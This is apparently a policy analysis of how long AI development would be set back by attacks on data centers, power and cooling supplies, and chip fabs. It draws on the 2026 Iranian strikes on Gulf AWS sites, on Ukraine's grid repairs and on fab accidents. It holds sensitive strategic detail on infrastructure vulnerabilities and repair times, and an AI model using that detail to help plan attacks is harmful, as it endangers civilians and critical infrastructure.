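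Anthropic's rental of xAI's data center suggests how fast such a deal can go in peacetime. When Anthropic announced the deal in May 2026, it expected access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips "within the month", Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported. The chips were already installed and the owner wanted to rent them out. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in two clusters, and either side can cancel, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which cites the prospectus of xAI's owner, SpaceX.

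After an attack, a lab might struggle to find a free cluster whose owner was willing to rent it out. Rental prices per chip-hour had risen about 30% by May 2026, which Epoch AI links to tight supply. Few large clusters stand idle, so a cloud company would usually have to move another tenant out. It could do so if the tenant's contract allowed it or the lab paid enough to buy the tenant out. A lab worried about losing its main site could arrange this in advance by paying a cloud company for the right to take over a second site in an emergency, much as other businesses pay for backup offices.

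A government could also order the change. In the United States, the obvious law to use is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president put national defense contracts ahead of other customers' orders and allocate materials, services and facilities. Congress has to renew these powers periodically. The government would have to argue that a private lab's training run served national defense, and the displaced tenants might sue. It is unclear how quickly a cloud company could clear a large cluster under such an order.

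Some surviving chips would not suit the job. Software written for Nvidia's chips needs adapting before it runs well on Google's or Amazon's, so a lab that already uses several kinds, as Anthropic does, has more clusters to choose from. Chips scattered over many small sites are of little use for one huge training run unless the lab can train across distant sites. The lab could still use them to serve customers and run small experiments, freeing one of its remaining large clusters for training.

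### What happens to an interrupted training run

During training, developers save copies of the model called checkpoints. A checkpoint contains the weights, a record of which data the training program has already used, and the optimizer state, which is a set of running averages that the program uses to decide how far to adjust each weight.

Developers need checkpoints even in peacetime, because large clusters often break down. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. It still kept the cluster doing useful work more than 90% of the time.

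Copying a checkpoint to another site is fairly easy. With a common training method, each weight takes about 14 bytes, so a checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights is about 14 terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second link could send that in about 20 minutes. If the lab copies a checkpoint off-site once a day, it loses at most a day of training. If it kept every checkpoint at the destroyed site, it may have to restart the run and lose months of training.

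With an off-site copy, the missing capacity sets the lab back far more than the missing work. For example, the lab might lose one day of training results, then about 180 days of computing while it looks for an equally large cluster. Restarting on different hardware adds some time as well, because engineers have to divide the model among a different number of chips, and perhaps adapt the software, before checking that training continues as before.

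### A lab that loses its largest site

Suppose a lab has 1.19 million H100-equivalents, 470,000 of them on one campus. An attack destroys that campus while the lab is using all of it for a training run with three months to go. The lab still has 720,000 H100-equivalents and a day-old checkpoint stored elsewhere.

A month later, the lab moves to a rented cluster of 300,000 H100-equivalents, which has 64% of the old cluster's compute. The last three months of training therefore take 4.7 months. Including the month of waiting, the lab finishes about 2.7 months late.

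The lab can shorten the delay if it also has a campus of 200,000 H100-equivalents and moves the run there during the month it waits. The run would get through almost two weeks' worth of its original schedule in that month, and would finish about two months late. The campus would have to stop its other work for the month, whether experiments or serving customers. A bigger cluster would help most. If the lab could rent a full 470,000 H100-equivalents after a month, the run would be only about a month late, even without help from the second campus.

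With the smaller rental, the lab has 1.02 million H100-equivalents, or 86% of what it had before. If orders for its other sites keep arriving fast enough to quadruple its compute every year, as OpenAI's compute did in 2024 and 2025, the lab passes its old total about five weeks after the attack. That estimate is optimistic, because some of those orders were probably meant for the destroyed campus.

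Renting 300,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $430 million a month at $1.95 an hour each, Epoch AI's central estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024. After an attack, chip owners could charge much more. The owner of the destroyed campus, most likely a cloud company, would have to decide whether to rebuild. If the campus had 600 megawatts of IT power, a new one would cost about $23 billion and probably open a year or more after the lab had finished its training run on the rented chips.

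Renting chips doesn't replace what the country lost, because the lab takes over chips that someone else was using. If the lab is American, the national stock is still smaller by 470,000 H100-equivalents, about 4% of what the United States had at the end of 2025. New deliveries would make up that loss in a little over two weeks.

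## What did the 2026 strikes on Gulf data centers show?

Six months after Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, Amazon was still replacing equipment and gave no date for reopening. Most customers at those sites had moved to other regions by then, and at least one had part of its service running again the day after the attack. The sites were ordinary cloud data centers, not frontier training clusters, but this is probably the best public record so far of how a large technology company recovers from a military strike.

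### Five months of strikes

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), groups its data centers into regions. Each region has at least three zones, far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one should not disable the others. On March 1, 2026, drones struck two AWS data centers in the UAE, and another drone landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). The UAE region lost two of its three zones at once.

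Amazon first said only that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire", as quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. A day later, the company confirmed the drone strikes and said they had caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply. It added that firefighting had in some cases caused water damage.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the strikes and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). The American military uses AWS to run the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its work. Nothing in Iran's stated reasons suggests that it wanted to slow AI development.

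The threats soon extended to other companies. In March, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of 29 offices, data centers and research sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. *Data centres are war targets now* (2026) counts six belonging to IBM, five each to Amazon and Microsoft, four to Google, and three each to Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. Statement's *Middle East* reported that around the start of April, the Guards threatened to retaliate against 17 American technology firms if more Iranian officials were killed, and also threatened a one-gigawatt data center under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI's Stargate project.

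The Guards set a deadline of 8 p.m. on April 1 and urged employees and people living nearby to leave. That day, an Iranian strike started fires at the Bahrain headquarters of the telecom operator Batelco, which hosts AWS equipment, according to Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026). On April 2, the Guards said they had hit an Oracle data center in Dubai. Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai* reported that the Dubai government denied this, and Oracle did not confirm it. A strike also reportedly hit a bank's data center in Tehran, so Iran may have suffered damage too.

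After a truce in the spring, Iran attacked two sites in Bahrain in July, one of them run by Batelco. Amazon did not confirm the attacks, but satellite images reviewed by Bloomberg showed damage at both sites, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. Amazon's status page showed no new disruption after the Revolutionary Guards announced a strike on July 21. BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* notes that the Bahrain region was already down. The July attacks may therefore have caused customers little further disruption at the time but left Amazon with much more to rebuild.

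### How Amazon's estimates grew

Amazon's recovery forecast went from hours to "prolonged" in less than a day, and by April it was months. TahawulTech's *AWS says recovery ‘many hours away’ after power disruption hits ME-CENTRAL-1*, Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026) and Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) report the early notices. The April estimate is from Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026).

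| Date (US Pacific time) | What Amazon told customers |
|---|---|
| March 2, just after midnight | Full recovery is many hours away |
| March 2, morning | At least a day |
| March 2, evening | Recovery will be "prolonged" |
| April 30 | Several months |
| September 15 | No date for reopening, and no way to restore data held only in Bahrain or in one UAE zone |

Amazon's first notices described a local power failure. It made its early estimates before engineers had checked the buildings, the power supply and whether it was safe to work there, so it knew little about the damage. EnterpriseAM reported that Amazon then planned to contact affected customers directly instead of posting public updates, although it did post some later. A state that attacked a rival's data centers would probably also struggle to find out how long they would be out of use.

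The outage lasted longer than the number of destroyed servers would suggest. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* cites internal reporting that one site lost 14 racks of servers, with damage to others. Big data centers can hold thousands of racks. In May, the article reported that full recovery was expected to take nearly half a year. In mid-September, more than six months after the strikes, Amazon promised only another update "in the coming months".

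The war accounts for some of that time. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that starting repairs was risky for Amazon because the spring truce could end at any moment. Amazon had good reason to be cautious, because the fighting did resume. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 29, 2026* (2026) describes an Iranian missile attack on July 28 that ended a four-day pause. Chip shortages could also make replacement parts hard to get, according to the Tom's Hardware article.

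Bahrain's record therefore reflects damage from several attacks. On March 2, Amazon reported only one Bahrain zone without power, but by September it described damage in several zones, more than its backup arrangements were designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). The UAE is a somewhat better test of a single attack, because the later strikes with known dates and confirmed damage were in Bahrain. Even there, Amazon could not recover the data in one of the zones hit on March 1 and was still working on the other two in September.

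### Moving out was faster than repair

The first day's outage took down around 60 services, including basic computing, storage and databases. Customers' own products depend on these, so the failures spread to businesses that had never dealt with Amazon directly. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, lists among the affected businesses three large Emirati banks, the payment platforms Hubpay and Alaan, and Careem, an app for taxis and food delivery. Christian calls the disruption regional and global, but Chan's description of it as localized and limited seems more accurate, since the businesses Christian names all operate in the Gulf.

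Some customers got around the damage quickly. Kong, a software company that hosted a service in the region, set up a temporary read-only version by March 2, according to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). Its customers could connect and download their settings but not change them. Kong also tried to move to undamaged zones in Bahrain, the nearest backup, but Bahrain was in the same war and critical AWS services there were not responding.

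Customers with copies of their data outside the Gulf could restore their systems in Europe, Asia or the United States. Those without outside copies depended on their data in the Gulf still being accessible. In May, the database company MongoDB told customers that their systems in Bahrain were down and could not be moved, and that there was no way to recover data stored only there (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026).

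Other customers had to wait because they could not legally restore their data abroad. Christian explains that many banks, hospitals and government agencies must keep their data inside the country. By September, Amazon said that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, but that had taken from days to months.

Amazon's own service recovered more slowly. Some systems in the UAE kept working throughout, but Amazon's status page still listed 37 disrupted services there at the end of April, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Amazon suspended billing in both regions and kept urging customers to leave them.

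Rebuilding has taken longest. A customer could be back at work in March while the building it had used was still closed in September, when Amazon said it was replacing the affected infrastructure. New servers will not restore data that was stored only on the old ones.

An AI developer that rents its compute would be in much the same position as these customers. Whether it lost days or months would depend much more on its backups and on finding chips elsewhere than on how quickly the owner repaired the site.

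### Where the investment went

*Iranian Attacks on GCC Data Centers* (Patel, 2026) reports that within days of the first strikes, foreign investors and insurers were reassessing the risks of building data centers in the Gulf. Commercial property insurance usually excludes acts of war, so owners may have to buy separate cover or bear the loss themselves. Neither Amazon nor its insurers seem to have published what the damage cost or who will pay for it.

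*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, gives scaring off investors as one plausible motive for the strikes. Gulf states have attracted technology companies with cheap land and energy and a reputation for peace and neutrality. A drone can damage that reputation much more easily than it can destroy the industry.

The clearest sign of trouble is at a planned five-gigawatt data center complex in the UAE. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would join the complex, and it was expected to use a fifth of the capacity. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease by September 2026. The strikes are probably not the whole explanation, because OpenAI had also not signed in the nine months between its announcement and the start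 of the war.

Other plans remained in place, at least officially. In April, Christian counted three new cloud regions still planned for the Middle East, two in Saudi Arabia and one in Israel. Amazon said in September that it remained committed to its customers in Bahrain and the UAE, and the Emirati government was considering underground data centers.

There is little sign that the strikes discouraged investment outside the Gulf. Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly for new infrastructure. A few weeks before its September announcement, it unveiled another $6 billion campus in Louisiana, bringing its planned investment there to about $18 billion for the year. Haranas quotes the head of an Amazon partner company, who hoped the losses would not disrupt these plans and stressed that AI computing capacity was already scarce.

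The industry as a whole kept investing in new data centers after the Gulf strikes, but the risk of attack gave companies a reason to build outside the region. That is bad for the UAE, whose AI plans rely on foreign companies that can choose another country. American and Chinese companies do most of their building at home, so if data centers there were attacked, they could not avoid the risk simply by leaving a small region. They might move projects to another part of the country, and their governments would have strong reasons to pay for rebuilding.

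### From cloud sites to training clusters

No developer is known to have delayed a frontier model because of the strikes. The UAE and Bahrain are two of Amazon's 39 regions, and customers could move to the others, nearly all of which were unharmed. If the world's AI compute doubles every nine months, it grew by about two-thirds during the six and a half months in which Amazon failed to reopen the damaged sites. The buildings were slow to restore, but the delay to American AI was probably close to zero.

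A strike on a frontier training cluster would do more harm than the Gulf strikes did, because few other sites could take over a leading lab's largest training run. Amazon's customers mostly needed modest amounts of ordinary computing, which is much easier to find. If an attacker hit several training clusters at once, the labs would compete for the few that survived, and some would find no suitable replacement.

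In other respects, a lab could move more easily than a bank. It doesn't need to keep a training run near its users, and data-residency rules would seldom stop it from moving the run to another part of its own country. But it must already have a recent checkpoint at another site, and a lab worried about theft has a reason to keep as few copies of its weights as possible. Keeping too few risks losing the weights altogether, as the customers in Bahrain lost their data.

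The repair times are even harder to apply to an attack on the United States or China. Amazon was rebuilding in small countries within easy reach of Iran, could earn money from its equipment elsewhere, and had little reason to send scarce servers into a war zone. The United States or China could rebuild thousands of kilometers from the damaged site and give the project priority over other customers. A government that considered the lost cluster vital would probably restore the capacity faster than Amazon has.

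On the other hand, Iran was not trying to keep Amazon's AI business from recovering. A state that attacked a rival's AI program to delay it would have strong reason to watch the repairs and threaten to strike again. Its threats alone could hold up the work, as the uncertain truce did in the Gulf. The estimate of one to two years for a new training cluster assumes that builders can work undisturbed. If they can't, the delay depends on how long the attacker is willing and able to keep up the threat.

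## How long would the loss of power or cooling stop AI work?

Losing its power supply would probably stop a large AI site for a few days to a few months. New transformers and turbines take years to arrive, so an outage could last a year or more, but only if the operator could not find spare equipment, temporary generators or electricity to divert from other customers, or if the attacker kept attacking.

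Power and cooling attract attention as targets because an AI site needs both constantly. Batteries and diesel generators can carry a data center through a short failure, but the fuel on site typically lasts only a day or two, after which the chips stop. The chips mostly survive, as do the building and the network, so once the supply returns, the developer can restart the servers, replace the few that fail and continue training from the last checkpoint. Cutting the power would therefore destroy far less property than bombing the data center, and might kill nobody at the site, but it would stop the work only until someone restored the supply.

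### From one connection to a regional grid

The smallest outages affect a single site's connection. Crews need 8 to 48 hours to restore one damaged transmission tower and five to six weeks to rebuild a whole overhead line, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy System Resilience*. Damage in several places at once takes longer to repair because the same specialists have to do all the work.

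Replacing a large transformer, which changes the voltage of electricity on its way to the user, can take years. The IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* reports waits of up to four years, twice as long as in 2021, based on a 2024 industry survey for the IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid*. *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, reports an average wait of 120 weeks in 2024, up from about 50 in 2021.

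The market may have improved a little since then. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* lists lead times of more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 for the largest, and forecasts a lot of new factory capacity in 2026. Power Peak Digest, a trade publication summarizing Rystad's findings, reports that lead times have largely stopped growing, though waits are still three to six years in some cases. Two to three years seems a reasonable guess for a large transformer ordered in late 2026.

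Losing a power plant matters less to a site on a big grid, because other plants can usually replace the lost output. A site that runs mainly on its own plant is more vulnerable, since gas turbines are even scarcer than transformers. Bobby Noble, who manages turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, writes that large turbines take more than five years to arrive and that one ordered now would, on average, start running in 2031. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) also reports five-year waits. But Siemens Energy was fully booked only until fiscal 2028 when S&P Global covered its results in June 2026, so a buyer who chose the right supplier might wait closer to three years.

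A whole region can be without power for months. Hurricane Maria cut off 1.6 million customers in Puerto Rico in 2017, and full restoration took nearly a year, according to the IEA. A large customer would rarely have to wait that long, because utilities restore power in stages and can choose whom to reconnect first.

| What needs repair or replacement | Published time |
|---|---|
| One transmission tower | 8–48 hours |
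| A whole overhead line | 5–6 weeks |
| A large transformer, newly ordered | About 2–4 years, in some cases up to 6 |
| A large gas turbine, newly ordered | About 3 to more than 5 years |
| A regional grid, as in Puerto Rico | Nearly a year for the last customers |

Oil & Gas 360 (2026) cites a BloombergNEF estimate of five years for an entire new gas-fired plant in 2025, up from three and a half in 2023. An AI developer that lost its own plant would almost certainly look for another source of electricity rather than wait that long.

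### Spares, generators and other people's electricity

Much of the delivery time for a turbine or transformer is spent waiting in a queue. GE Vernova, one of the three big turbine makers, had 116 gigawatts of orders waiting in August 2026, according to energy writer Mark Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026). Turbines for a one-gigawatt AI site would be less than 1% of that. A government could move the site to the front of the queue, or the site's owner could buy another customer's place. S&P Global reports that buyers already pay extra for faster delivery.

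One site can jump the queue for transformers, but this won't work if an attack creates demand for hundreds of them, because factories can't expand quickly. In pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026), an executive at the manufacturer Hitachi Energy says the machinery for making transformers takes two to four years to obtain. Projects also often need their own transformer designs, and the engineers who produce them need training.

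Spare transformers avoid the queue for new ones, provided they fit. Austria's grid operator has reduced its large transformers to four standard designs, so one spare can serve many places. DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy think tank, argues that storing standard parts near where crews will need them cuts restoration from weeks to days. Spares are also cheap compared with the sites they protect. Recent European orders for medium-sized transformers cost $30,000 to $35,000 per megavolt-ampere (roughly a megawatt), according to Power Peak Digest. At that price, a complete spare set for an 800-megawatt site would cost less than $30 million, plus storage and installation, while the site might cost more than $20 billion.

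If there is no spare, the operator can bring in mobile generators or small gas turbines. Many AI developers already know how to do this, because they generate their own power while they wait for a grid connection. A site that has kept those generators could restart at least some of its chips within days. But a gigawatt of temporary generation is hard to find at short notice, because the industry that makes generators and other power equipment is already overstretched. It also needs a steady supply of fuel.

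A utility with a working line to the site can also divert electricity from other customers. This may be the fastest remedy, since it requires no new power plant. But a gigawatt is about what 800,000 American homes use on average. The utility might free up that much in a mild season by paying factories to cut back, but during a heat wave or cold spell it might have to black out neighborhoods.

### Cooling

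Chips shut themselves down before they overheat badly, so a cooling failure usually interrupts work but damages little hardware. In November 2025, an accidental cooling failure at an otherwise working data center near Chicago halted futures trading at CME Group for about ten hours. If an attack wrecked the cooling equipment, the operator would need replacements, which usually take months to arrive. In the meantime, it could rent temporary cooling units and run as many chips as those units could cool.

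Fitting out a new data center takes about five months, which is a rough upper limit for the installation work. Refitting only the cooling in an intact building should be quicker, once the equipment has arrived.

Losing water matters most at sites that cool by evaporation. Others circulate water in a closed loop and need little more after the first filling. Utilities can often repair a water main within days, but repairing a damaged treatment plant could take months. Until the supply returns, the operator might run fewer chips, though in cold weather it might hardly need to cut back. A power outage can also cut off the water. When attacks left much of Kyiv without electricity and heating in January 2026, some districts also lost water, according to *Request for help from the embassy January 2026* (2026), an appeal for equipment. In such cases, the water should return soon after the electricity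 does.

### Ukraine's repairs since 2022

Russia has attacked Ukraine's power system for more than four years, and the results are the best evidence of how quickly a country can repair its grid under fire. Before 2022, Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts of power plants that it could turn on when needed, according to the IEA's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025). It lost 19 gigawatts in the first year to occupation, destruction and damage. After another wave of attacks in spring 2024, only 12 gigawatts remained.

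Repairs then went fairly well. Ukraine restored three gigawatts before the winter of 2024–25, and by October 2025 its energy ministry expected to have 17.6 gigawatts available. In the summer of 2025, the country exported more electricity than it imported.

Russian attacks undid most of this the next winter. The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) reported in March that Russia had damaged more than nine gigawatts of capacity since October, of which crews had partially restored 3.5. Officials planned to restore 6.2 of the nine gigawatts before the following winter, according to Delo.ua's *Україна має відновити 6,2 ГВт пошкодженої генерації до початку опалювального сезону*. But in August 2026 the energy minister still put total capacity at 12 gigawatts (Aris, 2026, *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity*), about the same as in spring 2024, though the two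 counts may not cover quite the same plants. By late November, Ukraine had stopped exporting electricity and was relying increasingly on imports (Shakhova, 2026, *Ukraine stops electricity exports as Russian attacks strain power grid*).

Russia destroyed a Ukrainian thermal power plant in spring 2024, Ukraine rebuilt it in less than a year and a half, and Russia severely damaged it again in September 2025. Rebuilding the plant took much less time than the five years needed for a new one on the open market, but Ukraine got very little use out of the rebuilt plant.

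Ukraine restored electricity service faster than it restored capacity. Even with much of the system in ruins, households had power for 78% of 2025 and went without it for 1,951 hours. During the worst of January 2026, however, parts of Kyiv had no power for 17 hours or more a day. Ukraine could ration the remaining electricity through rolling blackouts, and it could import more from its neighbors because it had joined the European grid in March 2022. Demand had also fallen, partly because the war had closed factories. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), from the Polish state research institute OSW, concludes that Russia significantly weakened the power system but again failed to paralyze it.

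Foreign equipment helped Ukraine, though less than the quantities suggest. The IEA reports that European programs sent about 11,500 generators and the United States more than 3,600 between 2022 and 2025. The largest could run a hospital, but a gigawatt AI site would need more than a thousand generators of that size. Lithuania gave Ukraine two large transformers that crews could install immediately, because both countries had inherited the same Soviet voltage levels. Much of the other donated equipment needed engineering work before it would fit. By January 2026, Ukrainian energy companies had no transformers left in reserve.

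Ukraine's small, scattered generators have survived much better than its big plants. Attacks have damaged or destroyed more than half of the country's centralized capacity but only 7% of its distributed capacity. That helps hospitals and waterworks more than it would help an AI developer, because the distributed generation that Ukraine's ministry reported commissioning in its March 2026 account totaled about 900 megawatts, less than one of the largest AI sites would use.

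The effects of a single attack on a rival's power system would therefore probably fade within months, as crews made repairs and operators rerouted electricity. Ukraine's capacity has stayed low because Russia has kept attacking, with about 4,500 attacks on energy infrastructure in 2025 alone. DiXi Group observes that unprotected facilities deteriorate faster than crews can restore them. An attacker would have to fight a long war to get the same result against the United States or China. Both have far larger grids than Ukraine, although they differ in how much power they can spare.

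### Three months idle, or destroyed

Suppose the lab from the earlier example keeps its largest campus but loses power there for three months, again with three months of the training run to go. If the lab waits, the run finishes three months late. If it rents the same 300,000 H100-equivalents after the first month, it completes about 1.3 months' worth of the run before the power returns. It then moves back to the campus and finishes 1.7 months late. If the attack had destroyed the campus, the run would have finished 2.7 months late.

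For the lab's research as a whole, assume that it advances in proportion to the share of its planned chips that the lab can use. The campus holds a fraction f of those chips at the start, and its share shrinks as deliveries to other sites continue. If the campus is out of use for T months, the research lost is

f·(1 − e^(−gT))/g

where g is again the growth rate of the chip stock. With f at 0.395 (470,000 of the lab's 1.19 million H100-equivalents) and a stock that doubles every nine months, a three-month outage costs 1.1 months of research. Destroying the campus, if the owner replaces it after a year, costs 3.1 months. At this rate of growth, better software accounts for about two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, so the lasting delays are about 0.7 and 2.0 months.

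| | Idle for three months | Destroyed, replaced after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training run, if the lab waits | 3 months late | 12 months late |
| Training run, if the lab rents after a month | 1.7 months late | 2.7 months late |
| Research lost, without renting | 1.1 months | 3.1 months |
| Lasting delay, without renting | 0.7 months | 2.0 months |
| Main cost | About $2 billion in lost use of the chips | About $23 billion to rebuild |

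The $2 billion is based on a price of $1.95 an hour for each idle chip, the same price used earlier for rented compute. At that price, each day without power wastes about $22 million of computing, so the owner would pay a great deal for a faster repair.

These formulas depend only on the length of the outage, so a campus that went without power for a year would lose as much time as one that took a year to replace. Short outages also add up. A site that lost power for as many hours as Ukrainian households did in 2025 would be idle for 81 days in total, plus the time needed to restart after each outage.

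The rental assumption is weakest for a regional blackout, which could stop several labs at once.

### Who else loses power

Cutting power only to the AI site would limit the harm to other people, but that kind of fault is also the easiest to repair, because the rest of the grid still works and the utility can focus on that one repair. To prolong the outage, an attacker would have to damage more of the grid, and the number of other people without power would rise much faster than the number of idle chips.

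Attacks on Ukraine give an idea of how many people can lose power or heating. One attack in October 2025 left 800,000 people in Kyiv without electricity. A year later, President Zelensky said that at least 550,000 families had lost power after a single night of strikes, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter*. In January 2026, more than 5,500 residential buildings in Kyiv had no heating while temperatures were well below freezing. Hospitals, water utilities and telephone networks can run on diesel generators for a while, but early in the war a fuel shortage threatened those too.

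An AI developer can cope with a blackout better than almost anyone else because it can afford its own generators and move its work to another region, while families and hospitals mostly have to stay where they are. If the government also judged the AI program vital to national security and gave it the first available electricity, everyone else would wait longer for power. The law of war restricts attacks on power systems largely because of the harm they do to civilians.

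## How long would the loss of chip fabs last, and when would it be felt?

Replacing a destroyed leading-edge fab would probably take three to five years, much longer than replacing a data center. But AI developers would hardly notice the loss for the first few months, while chips already on their way kept arriving.

### What a new fab requires

A leading-edge fab uses the most advanced manufacturing processes. Chipmakers name each generation of process after a length in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer ones. Most AI chips today come from the 5- and 3-nanometer lines of TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs.

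A large fab's equipment costs more than its building. The fab can cost more than $20 billion, including $4 billion to $6 billion for the building, according to Semiconductor Digest, which cites Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that has worked on almost 300 fabs. The equipment can include 2,000 machines in a clean room of 40,000 square meters, where filters remove dust that would ruin the chips.

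A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and small errors add up. If each of 500 steps ruined just one chip in a thousand, about 40% of the chips would be useless. The share of chips that work is called the yield. Engineers raise it by running wafers, finding out what went wrong and adjusting the machines, so even a fully equipped new fab produces few working chips at first.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he gave a figure of five to seven years, but that included developing a new process. A company rebuilding a fab for a process it already knew could skip that step, so three to five years is the better estimate of how long rebuilding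 would take.

Output from a new process rises gradually even when things go well. TSMC began high-volume production with its newest process, which makes 2-nanometer chips, in the last quarter of 2025. These chips brought in 3% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026). TSMC expects to double the output in 2027.

Construction times vary by country, but *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) found that 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. That figure excludes the time needed for permits and preparation.

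| Country | Average construction time | More recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 642 days (2010–2020) | About 20 months for one very large fab |
| China | 675 days (2010–2020) | No comparable figure |
| Japan | 584 days (1990–2020) | TSMC's second fab, under construction in October 2025, should start production in 2028 |
| United States | 918 days (2010–2020) | About 38 months, including design and permits |

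These averages include many fabs much simpler than the ones that make AI chips. Foreign companies such as Samsung own many of the big fabs in China, so the Chinese figure is better evidence about Chinese builders than about Chinese chipmakers.

TSMC's first fab in Arizona took nearly five years because of labor problems, rising costs and cultural barriers, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*. The five years must run from the announcement in May 2020, since construction began in 2021 and commercial production in the last quarter of 2024. TSMC now hopes to build fabs there in about two years, close to its usual pace in Taiwan. It has moved up the start of production at its second Arizona fab to the third quarter of 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026).

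### What accidents show about repair

Earthquakes and fires interrupt chip production fairly often, and manufacturers usually publish how long they take to recover.

TrendForce reported that after a strong earthquake in Taiwan on April 3, 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment working again within 10 hours and all of it before the end of the third day. In an earlier statement quoted by S&P Global, TSMC made an exception for some production lines in the areas that shook hardest. The buildings were sound, but TSMC had to scrap some wafers in production. It put its loss at about NT$3 billion after insurance.

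A weaker earthquake on January 21, 2025, cost more, about NT$5.3 billion ($161 million). Again there was no structural damage, according to TSMC (2025), and normal production resumed within a few days. A fab can lose weeks of work in such an earthquake even if its machines restart the next morning, because the replacement for each scrapped wafer has to go through the whole process from the start.

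Repairs take longer if machines need replacing. On March 19, 2021, a fire broke out at a Japanese factory of Renesas, which makes chips for cars. Renesas' *UPDATE 3* (2021) reports that the fire burned about 5% of one clean-room floor and, by the company's first count, 11 machines, or 2% of those in the building. The whole building stopped producing because its two floors worked as one line. Up to 1,600 people a day came from suppliers and construction companies to help, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021).

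Production restarted after 29 days at just under 10% of capacity. By then the company had counted 23 affected machines, but it expected to be back at full capacity by the end of May (Renesas, *UPDATE 6*, 2021). Production had reached 88% of capacity by that date and returned to 100% on June 24, more than three months after the fire. Shipments were due to recover about four weeks later.

The earthquake of March 11, 2011, had done much more damage at the same factory. Renesas first hoped to restart part of production in July, with help from more than 2,000 outside workers (Evertiq, 2011), but it started test production in late April and mass production in the first week of June. In its June update, Renesas (2011) expected supply to return to its pre-earthquake level by the end of September, partly with chips from other factories.

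| Event | Damage | Production restarts | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, April 2024 | Scrapped wafers, no structural damage | Mostly within hours | About three days for equipment |
| Taiwan, January 2025 | Scrapped wafers, no structural damage | Within days | A few days for normal production |
| Renesas fire, 2021 | 23 machines affected | 29 days | 97 days for production, about four months for shipments |
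| Japan earthquake, 2011 | Serious damage to the factory | Six weeks for tests, 12 weeks for mass production | More than six months for supply, as forecast in June |

### Why destruction would take longer

Renesas needed three months to recover from a fire that affected 23 machines, even though it still had its building, nearly all its equipment, its staff and a working process. It also found replacements quickly, securing 17 by the end of April, and temporarily managed without four other machines. A company that lost an entire fab would have to order most of its machines new, because no one keeps 2,000 spares in stock.

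Those orders would join a long queue. TSMC plans its purchases with equipment makers well in advance, and Wei said in April 2026 that the company was already trying to get machines sooner. If a country lost several fabs at once, they would all need the same builders, machines and specialists. The 1,600 people who helped Renesas each day were repairing one damaged building, and that many would not be enough to rebuild half a dozen ruined ones.

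Some capacity could return earlier. TSMC plans to build 13 advanced manufacturing and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, and five or six elsewhere. If some of these survived, TSMC could finish them first and give them the machines intended for other sites. A government might also waive permits and pay for work around the clock. But TSMC planned these plants as additions to its existing fabs, so using them as replacements would still leave the industry well short of the output it expected.

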